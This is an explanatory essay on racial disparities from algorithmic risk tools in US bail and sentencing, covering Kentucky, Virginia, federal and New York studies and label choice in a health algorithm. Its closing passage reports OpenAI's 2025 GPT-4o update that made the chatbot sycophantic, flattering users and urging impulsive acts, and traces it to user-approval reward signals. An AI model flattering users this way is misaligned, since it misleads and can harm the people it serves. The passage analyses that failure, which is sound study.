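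The bands came with no recommendation until June 2011, when the state legislature recommended that judges not set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. Money bail is a sum that a defendant must deposit to leave jail. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

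Two hypothetical defendants each had a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse. Each started with 13 points, but the second got a 14th for being unable to prove a means of support. The law recommended release without money bail for the first and made no recommendation for the second, although their predicted risks were almost the same. The extra point measured poverty, which also made the second defendant less likely to be able to pay bail.

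Defaults like this can produce a racial gap even if every judge follows them. Black defendants in Kentucky scored 6.4 on average and white defendants 5.3, so a smaller share of Black defendants fell in the bands with a lenient default. But most defendants in both groups fell in those bands. If the recommendation alone had decided bail, the share avoiding money bail would have been only 3.3 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants.

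### What Kentucky's judges did

The state's judges did not follow the risk assessment recommendations closely. According to a 2018 American Constitution Society report, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, after the state made risk assessment mandatory. Following the recommendations in every case would have raised it by 37 points. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

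Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the Kentucky law, drew attention to the gap between what a tool could achieve in theory and what it did in court. Judges who saw mostly white defendants became more lenient than other judges after the law passed. Once Stevenson accounted for each court's own changes over time, the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities.

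*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) found that the law led judges to set no money bail about 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, 90% of cases fell in those two bands, but judges set no money bail in only 32% of them. Release rose less than these bail decisions did, presumably because many of the defendants who benefited would have paid bail and been released anyway.

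To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the risk band, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. Even before the law, defendants who scored 13 were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those who scored 14, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the difference was 6.2 percentage points larger. Some judges may have started asking about the band only when the law required them to consider it, so Albright estimates the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for these borderline defendants.

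The recommendation changed decisions even when it gave judges no new information. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share without money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright argues that following the legislature's recommendation let judges share the blame for a release that went wrong. Judges otherwise risk more blame for releasing people than for detaining them, because a crime committed after release is visible, while nobody can see that a detained person would have stayed out of trouble.

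### Who benefited from the lenient default

Albright first reported in 2019, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, that judges did not extend this leniency equally. In a later presentation of the research, Albright states that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law took effect.

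These are the gaps across all cases:

| | How much more often white defendants avoided money bail |
|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 1.4 points |
| If the recommendation alone had decided | 3.3 points |
| After the recommendation, as judges decided | 9.3 points |

On these figures, differences in scores account for about a third of the final gap, and judges' responses account for the rest. Judges had not treated the two groups very differently before the law, so the reform, which was meant to keep people out of jail, created most of the disparity. Black defendants were still better off than before, but they gained less than white defendants did.

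Most of the gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges distrusting the recommendation when the defendant was Black. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the share was above 30%. Judges in the counties with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for defendants of all races. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for each additional 10 points in the Black share of that judge's defendants.

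This fits Stevenson's result. Training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would do little if most of them already do so within their own courtrooms. To reduce the disparity, the state would have to find out why courts with many Black defendants ignored the default. Those courts may have had more experienced judges, more contested elections, or more released defendants who missed court. The 2025 version of Albright's paper concentrates on the effect of recommendations and leaves out the racial comparison, so the evidence on race comes from earlier versions.

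*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, attributes the disparities to risk assessment tools and suggests "perhaps completely revitalizing the algorithm itself." A better algorithm might reduce the 3.3-point gap that comes from the scores, but it would not reduce the larger part of the disparity, which arose among people with the same score.

### Two studies of sentencing in Virginia

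Virginia began using risk assessment at sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score leads to a recommendation for diversion to a sentence such as probation instead of jail or prison. The state wanted to divert a large share of low-risk offenders. It also introduced a tool that allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be imprisoned than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, although judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it.

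Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing sentences before and after the state adopted it, using offenders it did not apply to as a comparison group. Low-risk defendants received shorter sentences and high-risk defendants longer ones, so total imprisonment did not change. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

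Judges overrode the tool partly because they had aims other than preventing crime. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and it would have raised it by 15 points if judges had fully complied. A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may therefore be choosing leniency rather than misjudging the risk.

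Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others, but judges already sentenced them more harshly before they had the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because of the difference in scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again found no detectable gains in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

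A study led by Yi-Jen Ho found more favourable results for the tool, at least for low-risk offenders. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes its analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

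Ho's figures are compatible with the finding that total imprisonment stayed the same, because they cover only people whom the tool rated low risk. Stevenson and Doleac also found that this group received shorter sentences, but they counted the longer sentences given to high-risk defendants as well.

Ho also found that judges disproportionately refused alternative punishments to Black offenders whom the tool had rated low risk. Compared with similar white offenders, Black offenders were about 6% less likely to receive an alternative punishment, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Ho found unequal leniency among people with low scores, while Stevenson and Doleac found it among people with high scores. In both studies, judges treated Black and white defendants with comparable scores differently, and a fairer score would not prevent that.

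Ho's claim that following the tool also reduces reoffending is weaker. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative and the judge agreed, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. But judges may have incarcerated people who seemed riskier for reasons the score did not include. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by comparing people close to the cut-off, and found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending in this group for up to seven years after sentencing.

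### The fall in federal disparities after 2011

Before a federal judge decides whether to detain a defendant, a pretrial services officer makes a recommendation with the help of the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* analysed more than 650,000 cases and found that the racial disparity in officers' recommendations fell by 75% from 2004 to 2024, with a significant and lasting drop after 2011, when the PTRA reached full use.

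The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the tool caused the fall. The 75% decline covers twenty years, and the PTRA cannot explain any part of it that came in the seven years before full use. Other things may also have changed around 2011, including officers' training, detention policy, and the mix of charges that prosecutors brought. If prosecutors brought fewer of the kinds of cases in which officers usually recommended detention for Black defendants, the gap would have narrowed even if officers judged similar people the same way as before.

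Researchers could test the tool's effect more directly if some districts began using it well before others. If the disparity fell in each district soon after adoption, but not in districts that had not yet adopted it, nationwide changes could not explain the difference. The Virginia study used a similar comparison with offenders who were not eligible for the tool.

The federal figures also cover only recommendations, not detention. Judges could have responded to more even recommendations by overriding them more often for one group, as happened in Kentucky. The data would have to link each recommendation to the judge's decision to show whether detention also became more even.

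### Experiments with and without a score

Experiments make it easier to identify the effect of a score, because researchers control who sees it. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran an online experiment in which members of the public read short descriptions of defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw a tool's prediction.

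Participants who saw the prediction still did worse than the tool would have done alone. The tool also led them to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants, a pattern that Green and Chen call "disparate interactions". This suggests that a score can increase bias through the person who reads it, even when no judge is pursuing leniency or worrying about re-election. But the participants had no legal training and their decisions didn't affect anyone's liberty, so the size of the effect may be quite different in court.

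A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the same question with real cases. The court gave the judge PSA scores for randomly selected cases and withheld them for the others, so any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions must come from the tool.

Giving the judge the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or on racial differences in them. Its recommendations also did not make cash bail decisions more accurate at separating people who would go on to misbehave from people who would not. The researchers estimated that the PSA alone would have classified defendants less accurately than the judge. A large language model they tested as another replacement also did worse than the judge.

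This study has the strongest design of the studies of judges described here, but it covers only one county and one stage of a case, and it could have missed a modest effect on the racial gap. The result is still a reason not to assume that adopting a tool will change a court's decisions, for better or worse.

### Comparing tools with unaided judges

A county deciding whether to adopt a risk assessment tool needs to compare it with its own judges, who can also be biased, rather than with an ideal of equal treatment, as critics often do. Economists studied bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia by looking at defendants whom judges released but came close to detaining. If judges had applied the same standard to everyone, Black and white defendants in this borderline group would have been equally likely to be arrested again. Instead, the white defendants were about 20 percentage points more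 likely to be rearrested, which implies that Black defendants had to seem much safer to be released. Looking only at borderline cases avoids infra-marginality, the problem that made simple success rates a misleading test of police searches.

If judges make errors like this, a tool could in principle improve on their decisions for every group. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) simulated replacing bail judges with an algorithm. According to Stevenson and Doleac's summary, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, and could also reduce racial disparities.

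The simulation and the Dane County trial differ in design as well as results. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a machine-learning algorithm that had the final say, whereas the PSA is a short points scale that the judge was free to disregard. Even the estimate in which the PSA made the decisions itself concerned a much simpler tool. Stevenson and Doleac add that such simulations may exaggerate judges' mistakes, because the simulations count leniency to young people as an error in prediction.

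*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 articles on what happened after agencies introduced risk assessment tools. All the articles were from the United States, and most were about pretrial decisions.

| Effect of the tool on racial or ethnic disparities | Articles |
|---|---|
| No effect | 10 |
| Reduced disparities | 8 |
| Harsher treatment of Black people | 2 |
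| Harsher treatment of white people | 1 |

Lawson and colleagues reasonably conclude that no strong or consistent evidence shows the tools worsen disparities, but the evidence is limited. They rated only six of the articles as strong and eight as weak, and found few good studies that measured disparities both before and after a tool was introduced. Three articles evaluated a juvenile justice programme that introduced a risk tool alongside other changes, so those changes might explain the results.

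Counting articles also hides differences among their findings. "No effect" can mean that researchers measured a change close to zero, or that they had too few cases to detect a change. Seven of those ten articles found racial disparities before the tool came into use, afterward, or both, so "no effect" does not mean equal treatment. The Virginia study is one of the two counted as finding harm to Black defendants, although Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of a statewide effect and reported the increase only in the most responsive courts.

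In one study in the review, by Sloan (2020), a court adopted a pretrial tool developed in Ohio. Before that, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 10% less likely than white defendants to be released without a financial condition and 40% more likely to be detained. Both gaps narrowed afterward. In another study, by Lowder and colleagues (2023), release without a financial condition increased for both Black and white defendants, but the disparity in release stayed about the same.

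A simple sum helps to explain the variation:

gap in decisions = gap in recommendations + gap added by overrides

A tool will reduce disparity if this total is smaller than the gap that unaided judges would produce. A recommendation with some racial gap can therefore reduce disparity where judges have been treating similar people very differently, as they seem to have done in Sloan's study, but it can increase disparity where the existing gap is small. Kentucky's gap would have risen from 1.4 points to 3.3 even if judges had followed every recommendation, although about 90% of all defendants would then have avoided money bail, compared with 31% before.

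The fairness of a tool is therefore partly independent of how fairly it is used. Overrides can reduce the disparity if judges correct for a score that overstates one group's risk. A judge who knows that a defendant's record consists of drug arrests from a heavily policed street might reasonably discount the score. In Kentucky and Virginia, however, overrides mostly added to the disadvantage of Black defendants.

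### Changing the default

The evidence is strongest for changing what the tool recommends. When Kentucky introduced its lenient default, it kept the same checklist, bands and judges, and decisions changed substantially. An agency could therefore reduce detention without building a new model, by raising the cut-off or attaching a less severe default to each band.

Defaults can also make decisions harsher. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations for release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole fall. The public needs to know an agency's cut-offs and defaults as well as its formula, because two agencies could publish the same checklist and detain very different numbers of people.

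Kentucky's experience shows that a default does not necessarily narrow a racial gap. The most direct way to prevent unequal overrides would be to make some defaults binding, for example by releasing every low-risk defendant without a judge's decision, though disparities from the scores themselves would remain. The obvious group to start with would be people charged with the least serious offences, because judges already release most of them and their judgment adds least in these cases.

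In one US bail system, researchers compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the tool lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Requiring judges to follow the algorithm would improve on most of these judges' decisions but lose what the best judges know.

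### Asking for reasons and monitoring overrides

A milder remedy is to let judges override the tool but require them to explain why. Kentucky already required a reason, but judges still overruled the default in most cases, and the racial gap still appeared. This is not a strong test of the idea because, according to Albright, judges could depart from the recommendation "by saying a few words" on the phone. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky's judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

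A stricter version would require a written reason that names a fact missing from the score, and would have someone review it. Ho similarly proposes that judges pause and reconsider before departing from the tool's advice, and that policymakers give them feedback. The Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County studies tested neither measure. Both would also add work to overrides that favour the defendant, which could discourage the leniency that protected young people in Virginia. An agency might therefore require reasons only when a judge is harsher than the default.

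Monitoring by race would at least show an agency whether it has a problem. It needs a record of each score, recommendation and decision, along with the judge and the defendant's race. It can then calculate, within each risk band, how often judges were harsher than the default and how often they were more lenient. Kentucky's results show why the agency should make the comparison in two ways:

- If Black and white defendants with the same score fare differently before the same judge, the agency can look at that judge's reasons.
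- If each judge treats the groups alike but courts with more Black defendants override more, the agency needs to look at differences between courts.

A statewide average would mix these two patterns. Averages can also hide how much judges vary. In one jurisdiction, researchers found that 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The researchers could not explain half of that variation with anything they knew about the judges.

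None of these studies shows that publishing such figures changes judges' behaviour. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a tool can carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. Elected judges must also weigh the risk of a release that goes wrong against any criticism of their override rates. A state could test whether these reports change behaviour by sending them to judges in randomly chosen courts a year before the rest, then comparing how the racial gap in overrides changed in each group.

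## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Every explanation described so far predicts that courts will treat more Black than white defendants as dangerous, including more of those who would have stayed out of trouble. To choose between them, an analyst has to test something on which they differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test | Data needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
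| Biased records | People who offend equally have unequal records and scores | Match people on estimated offending instead of arrests | Surveys of offending, and local arrest rates | No gap in scores among people who offend equally |
| Poor label | The racial gap changes with the outcome predicted | Rescore the same people with a different label | Several outcomes for each person, ideally including self-reports | A similar gap under every label |
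| Poor fit or faulty software | Predictions are wrong for local people, or scores differ from the published formula | Check calibration by group, and run invented cases through the software | Recent local outcomes and the formula | Accurate predictions for each group, and matching scores |
| Different reoffending rates | Groups differ in offending even when police are not the source | Compare offending in sources outside the police | Victim surveys and self-reports | Equal offending but unequal arrests |
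| Conflicting fairness measures | Unequal base rates produce much of the error gap | Calculate the gap that the base rates alone would produce | Ratings and outcomes by group | A large gap where base rates are equal |
| Uneven use of scores | Decisions differ by race among people with the same score | Hold the score fixed and compare decisions | Score, recommendation, decision, judge and race | Equal decisions at every score |

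A county can test whether the choice of label affects the disparity by training the same kind of model twice on the same people, once to predict any new arrest and once to predict another outcome, such as a missed court date. The two outcomes have different base rates, so the county should compare who ranks highest, not the scores themselves. If, for example, Black defendants make up 60% of the riskiest third under the first label and 50% under the second, the choice of label affects the disparity. The comparison does not show which label is fairer, because groups may differ in how often they miss court for reasons unrelated to crime.

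The calibration test also cannot detect uneven policing when the label is re-arrest. Comparing judges' decisions for people with the same score avoids this problem, because differences in score cannot explain a racial gap in those decisions. The gap may still come from information the judge had that was not in the tool's data.

Checking that software follows its rules is also different from checking that the rules serve their purpose. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, ran both checks on bc2, their own program for removing references to race from police reports before California prosecutors decide on charges. The program removed everything the state requires from 96.7% of the narratives they tested. But the state's rules leave in clues such as addresses, and removing those too eliminated 43.1% of the remaining information that could predict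 the arrested person's race. OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, would have failed both checks, because the software misapplied a formula that was a poor fit for Dutch defendants.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Court data don't show what the people whom judges detained would have done if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated those outcomes from differences between judges. They used New York City cases that 268 judges decided between 2008 and 2013, the same cases as in their study of algorithms.

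Researchers often compare release rates after controlling for age, charge and criminal record. This method misses differences in risk that don't appear in the case file, and it can hide a disparity caused by differences in criminal records. If biased policing gave a defendant a longer record, and the judge detained him because of it, controlling for the record removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. The team instead compared Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

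The method has five steps:

1. **Find cases that chance assigned to judges.** New York rotates judges through court shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place could come before a lenient judge or a strict one. Both kinds of judge therefore see similar people.
2. **Calculate two rates for each judge.** These are the share of defendants released and, among those released, the share who missed court or had a new arrest. The team did this separately for Black and white defendants.
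3. **Compare lenient and strict judges.** Strict judges release mainly the safest people, so misconduct tends to rise as judges release more. In a simplified example, judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct among 28% of those released. Judges who release 80% see 31%, and judges who release 90% see 34%.
4. **Extend the line to a judge who releases everyone.** In the example, misconduct rises by 3 points for every 10 extra points of release, so this imaginary judge would see 37%. Nobody is missing from that judge's results, so 37% is an estimate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detained.
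5. **Compare people with the same potential.** The estimates from step 4 give the total number of people in each group who would and would not misbehave. Dividing the number released by these totals gives a release rate for each kind of person.

In New York, extending the lines gives an estimated misconduct rate of 34.6% for all white defendants and 43.6% for all Black defendants. Among defendants whom judges released, the rates were 26.6% and 33.2%.

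For the fifth step, take 100 white defendants. About 65 would have stayed out of trouble if released, and judges released about 56 of them. The same calculation for everyone else gives:

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble | 85.5% | 83.1% | 2.4 points |
| Would miss court or be arrested | 59.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 points |
| Everyone, as judges decided | 76.5% | 69.7% | 6.8 points |
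| Everyone, if both groups had the same mix of potential | 75.3% | 71.0% | 4.2 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

The last row combines the first two, weighting them by the shares of all defendants who would have misbehaved (about 39%) and who would not. The estimate of this combined gap is much more certain than the estimates of the two separate gaps.

### The results for New York's judges

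The gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was 6.8 percentage points overall and 4.2 points (62% of the total) among defendants with the same misconduct potential. The other 2.6 points reflected the higher estimated risk among Black defendants. Closing the 4.2-point gap would have required judges to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year or detain that many more white defendants. About 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

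The main analysis counted Hispanic people as white or Black according to their recorded race. When the team instead compared non-Hispanic white defendants with all Black and Hispanic defendants, the gap was 11.2 points.

The 4.2 points include any effect of judges relying on criminal records that uneven policing had lengthened, as well as any prejudice. Controlling for charge, record and other characteristics reduced the gap by 0.7 points, which suggests that part of it arose through those characteristics. The other 2.6 points reflect policing as well as behaviour, because police decide who gets arrested again.

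The method also showed which judges had the largest gaps. The gaps tended to persist from the first half of a judge's cases to the second. In a simulation, closing the estimated gap for the fifth of judges with the largest gaps reduced the average gap by 36%. The simulation used separate release quotas for each race, regardless of whether they would be legal.

A county without the staff for this analysis could start with each judge's raw gap in release rates, which closely tracked the adjusted gap in New York. It should not aim to reduce the raw gap to zero, because doing so for every judge in the simulation left white defendants almost 2 percentage points less likely to be released than Black defendants with the same potential.

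### The assumptions behind the estimate

The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges at random and that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release. It does not require a theory of how judges decide, or that all judges rank defendants in the same order. Arnold and colleagues tested the first assumption and found that defendants' characteristics had little relation to their judge's leniency, though the test came closer to rejecting random assignment for Black defendants (p = 0.101) than for white defendants (p = 0.300). The second assumption is plausible because bail judges handle only one stage of a case, but nobody can test it directly.

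The largest uncertainty is how to extend the line. The 4.2-point estimate comes from a flexible curve that gives most weight to the most lenient judges. A straight line and a simple curve both gave 5.4 points, or 79% of the raw gap. The team also calculated limits on the gap without extending any line, by assuming that either all or none of the people detained by judges with a 90% release rate would have misbehaved. Those limits were about 4 and 7 points.

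If 34.6% is right for white defendants, the rate for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. That 17-point difference in risk would be almost twice the largest estimate. The result is less certain if judges' leniency changed over time in different ways. Allowing for this gave similar estimates, but they were too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

The calculation also depends on which outcome is used as the label. If police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the method overstates their risk and understates the racial gap between defendants who pose the same risk. The team repeated the calculation using only missed court dates, which depend less on policing and are the only risk New York law tells bail judges to consider. The gap was similar, at 5.1 points, so police bias in new arrests probably didn't create it.

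### The same method applied to algorithms

To test an algorithm, Arnold and colleagues also had to estimate, for each group, the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would recommend for release but who would misbehave. They could observe this only among defendants whom judges released, so they calculated the share for each judge and extended the line in the same way.

They trained a machine learning model on 38 inputs, mostly about the charge and criminal history, and left out race, ethnicity and gender. They set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. This model produced the racial gaps given earlier, 10.4 points overall and 7.9 points among people with the same potential. A simpler model, based on the PSA's published inputs, had gaps of 9.1 and 6.7 points.

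Most of the first model's gap arose among people who would have misbehaved. The team's estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants (the false negative rates). Among people who would not have misbehaved, the gap was only about 2.5 points and not statistically significant. An analyst who checked only false positive rates, the measure at the centre of *Machine Bias*, could therefore have missed most of this model's disparity.

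At the same overall release rate, the model's gap was 7.9 points and the judges' was 4.2. Replacing the judges with this model would probably have widened the disparity, even though the model predicted better than they did and did not use race as an input.

### What an algorithm could change in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues also used New York data to simulate replacing bail judges with an algorithm. In the simulation, the algorithm's better predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

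This finding is compatible with the 7.9-point gap that Arnold and colleagues measured. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an agency could combine better predictions with smaller disparities, not that every accurate algorithm would. Arnold and colleagues modelled their algorithm on the earlier one but applied a single cut-off without trying to reduce the racial gap. Kleinberg and colleagues also measured the racial makeup of the jail population, whereas Arnold and colleagues compared the treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. A jail population can become more racially balanced while such people are still treated unequally.

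The conclusions depend on the label to different degrees. Once an algorithm has chosen whom to detain, researchers can count the detainees by race without knowing what they would have done if released. The claims about crime require knowing what defendants did or would have done if released, including those whom judges had jailed. The main simulation used "crime" to mean missing court, so the 24.7% is a reduction in missed court dates, not robberies or assaults. Uneven patrols have little effect on this label. The algorithm also reduced every category of crime the team examined, including violent crime, so the direction of the result does not depend on missed court dates alone. But those other categories were measured by arrests, so the size of the benefit could change if police catch some groups more often.

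### Why court data cannot separate policing from behaviour

Extending the line recovers outcomes that detention hid, but not offences that the police never discovered. A judge who released everyone would still see only the new arrests. In the table below, County 1 is the earlier hypothetical example of unequal policing. County 2 has a different problem but identical court records:

| | Reoffend | Chance that the offence leads to arrest | Have a new arrest |
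|---|---|---|---|
| County 1, group A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| County 1, group B | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| County 2, group A | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| County 2, group B | 30% | 40% | 12% |

In County 1, the whole racial difference comes from policing, while in County 2 it all comes from behaviour. If the inputs and scores also look the same, no calibration test, new model or comparison of judges can distinguish the two counties, even with a larger sample.

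Evidence that separates the effects of enforcement from those of behaviour has to come from people's own accounts of what they or others did. Zilka and colleagues used surveys to estimate unrecorded offences, and Fogliato and colleagues used crimes that victims had reported to the police. Any estimate of how much enforcement and behaviour each contribute to the disparity is therefore only as reliable as these sources.

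### Why the causes do not have fixed shares

When several explanations are true of the same county, the percentage of the disparity attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the analyst removes the causes.

Suppose 40% of group A reoffend and half of those people are arrested again, while 30% of group B reoffend and 30% of those are arrested again. The re-arrest rates are 20% and 9%, a gap of 11 points. The analyst can give group A the lower rates of group B in either order:

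| | Points due to policing | Points due to reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise policing first | 8 | 3 |
| Equalise reoffending first | 6 | 5 |

Both calculations are correct. Their answers differ because the causes multiply, so extra reoffending adds more arrests when the police catch more of it. An analyst could average the results from the two orders and report 7 and 4 points, but that is a convention for dividing the overlap, and more data would not remove the need for a convention.

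In the New York study, Arnold and colleagues built a second model to find out why judges treated defendants differently when they had the same potential for misconduct. They estimated that judges applied a stricter threshold to Black defendants, releasing white defendants at a higher level of risk. They also found that judges were worse at telling risky Black defendants from safe ones. This inaccuracy helped Black defendants on average, because judges who can't tell how risky a person is rely more on the group average, which was low enough for release.

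The model's starting gap was 4.7 points, slightly above the main estimate. The team then removed the two differences, separately and together, first by changing how judges in the model treated Black defendants and then by changing how they treated white defendants instead.

| | Gap after changing treatment of Black defendants | Gap after changing treatment of white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
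| Same threshold | −4.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Same ability to judge risk | 9.5 points | 13.6 points |
| Both | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |

A negative number means white defendants were less likely to be released than Black defendants with the same potential. In the first column, equalising the threshold reduces the gap by 8.9 points if this change is made first, but only 5.6 points if it is made second. Both figures exceed the original gap because the judges' difficulty in reading Black defendants' risk had been hiding part of the effect. In the second column, making both changes leaves a larger gap than making neither.

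A county choosing a repair needs to know how much that repair alone would change the disparity. In the example of groups A and B, equalising policing alone would remove 8 points and equalising reoffending alone would remove 5. Adding these figures would not predict the effect of doing both, because they total 13 points and the gap is only 11.

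## Applying the same diagnoses to other learned systems

The surest way to find out how much a repair changes a system's results is to make the repair and measure them again. Researchers have tested most repairs to risk assessment tools only in simulations, but developers and agencies have acted on similar diagnoses in health care, child protection and AI chatbots. Some of them compare their work with criminal justice. Where they don't, the comparison is an inference, and it is weaker where the two systems work differently.

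### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The algorithm scores patients each year using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile are automatically identified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asks their doctor to consider it.

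The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with how ill the patients were and how much their care cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the costs of their care were almost equal. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

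The label explains both results. The developers trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore gave a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and prejudice among doctors may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

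This algorithm would have passed a calibration check against cost, just as a tool that overstates one group's offending can pass a check against re-arrest. Obermeyer and colleagues draw the same parallel, pointing out that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups, and that hiring and credit algorithms have similar problems.

To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

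| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, which is a good trade-off if the programme is meant to help sick people.

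The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The experiment used existing records, and the manufacturer had not yet put the new label into use, so the 84% describes a change in scores, and how much patients' care would have changed is unknown.

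The hospital also had people review the scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

A county could not simply copy this fix, since courts have no comparable record of offending. Even the health label is imperfect, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate how ill they are.

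### Approval ratings and a flattering chatbot

A poor label can also distort a chatbot's training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

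OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

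A hypothetical example shows how changing the weighting can have this effect. The main signal gives an honest criticism of someone's business plan 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while users' ratings give the criticism 4 and the flattering answer 9.

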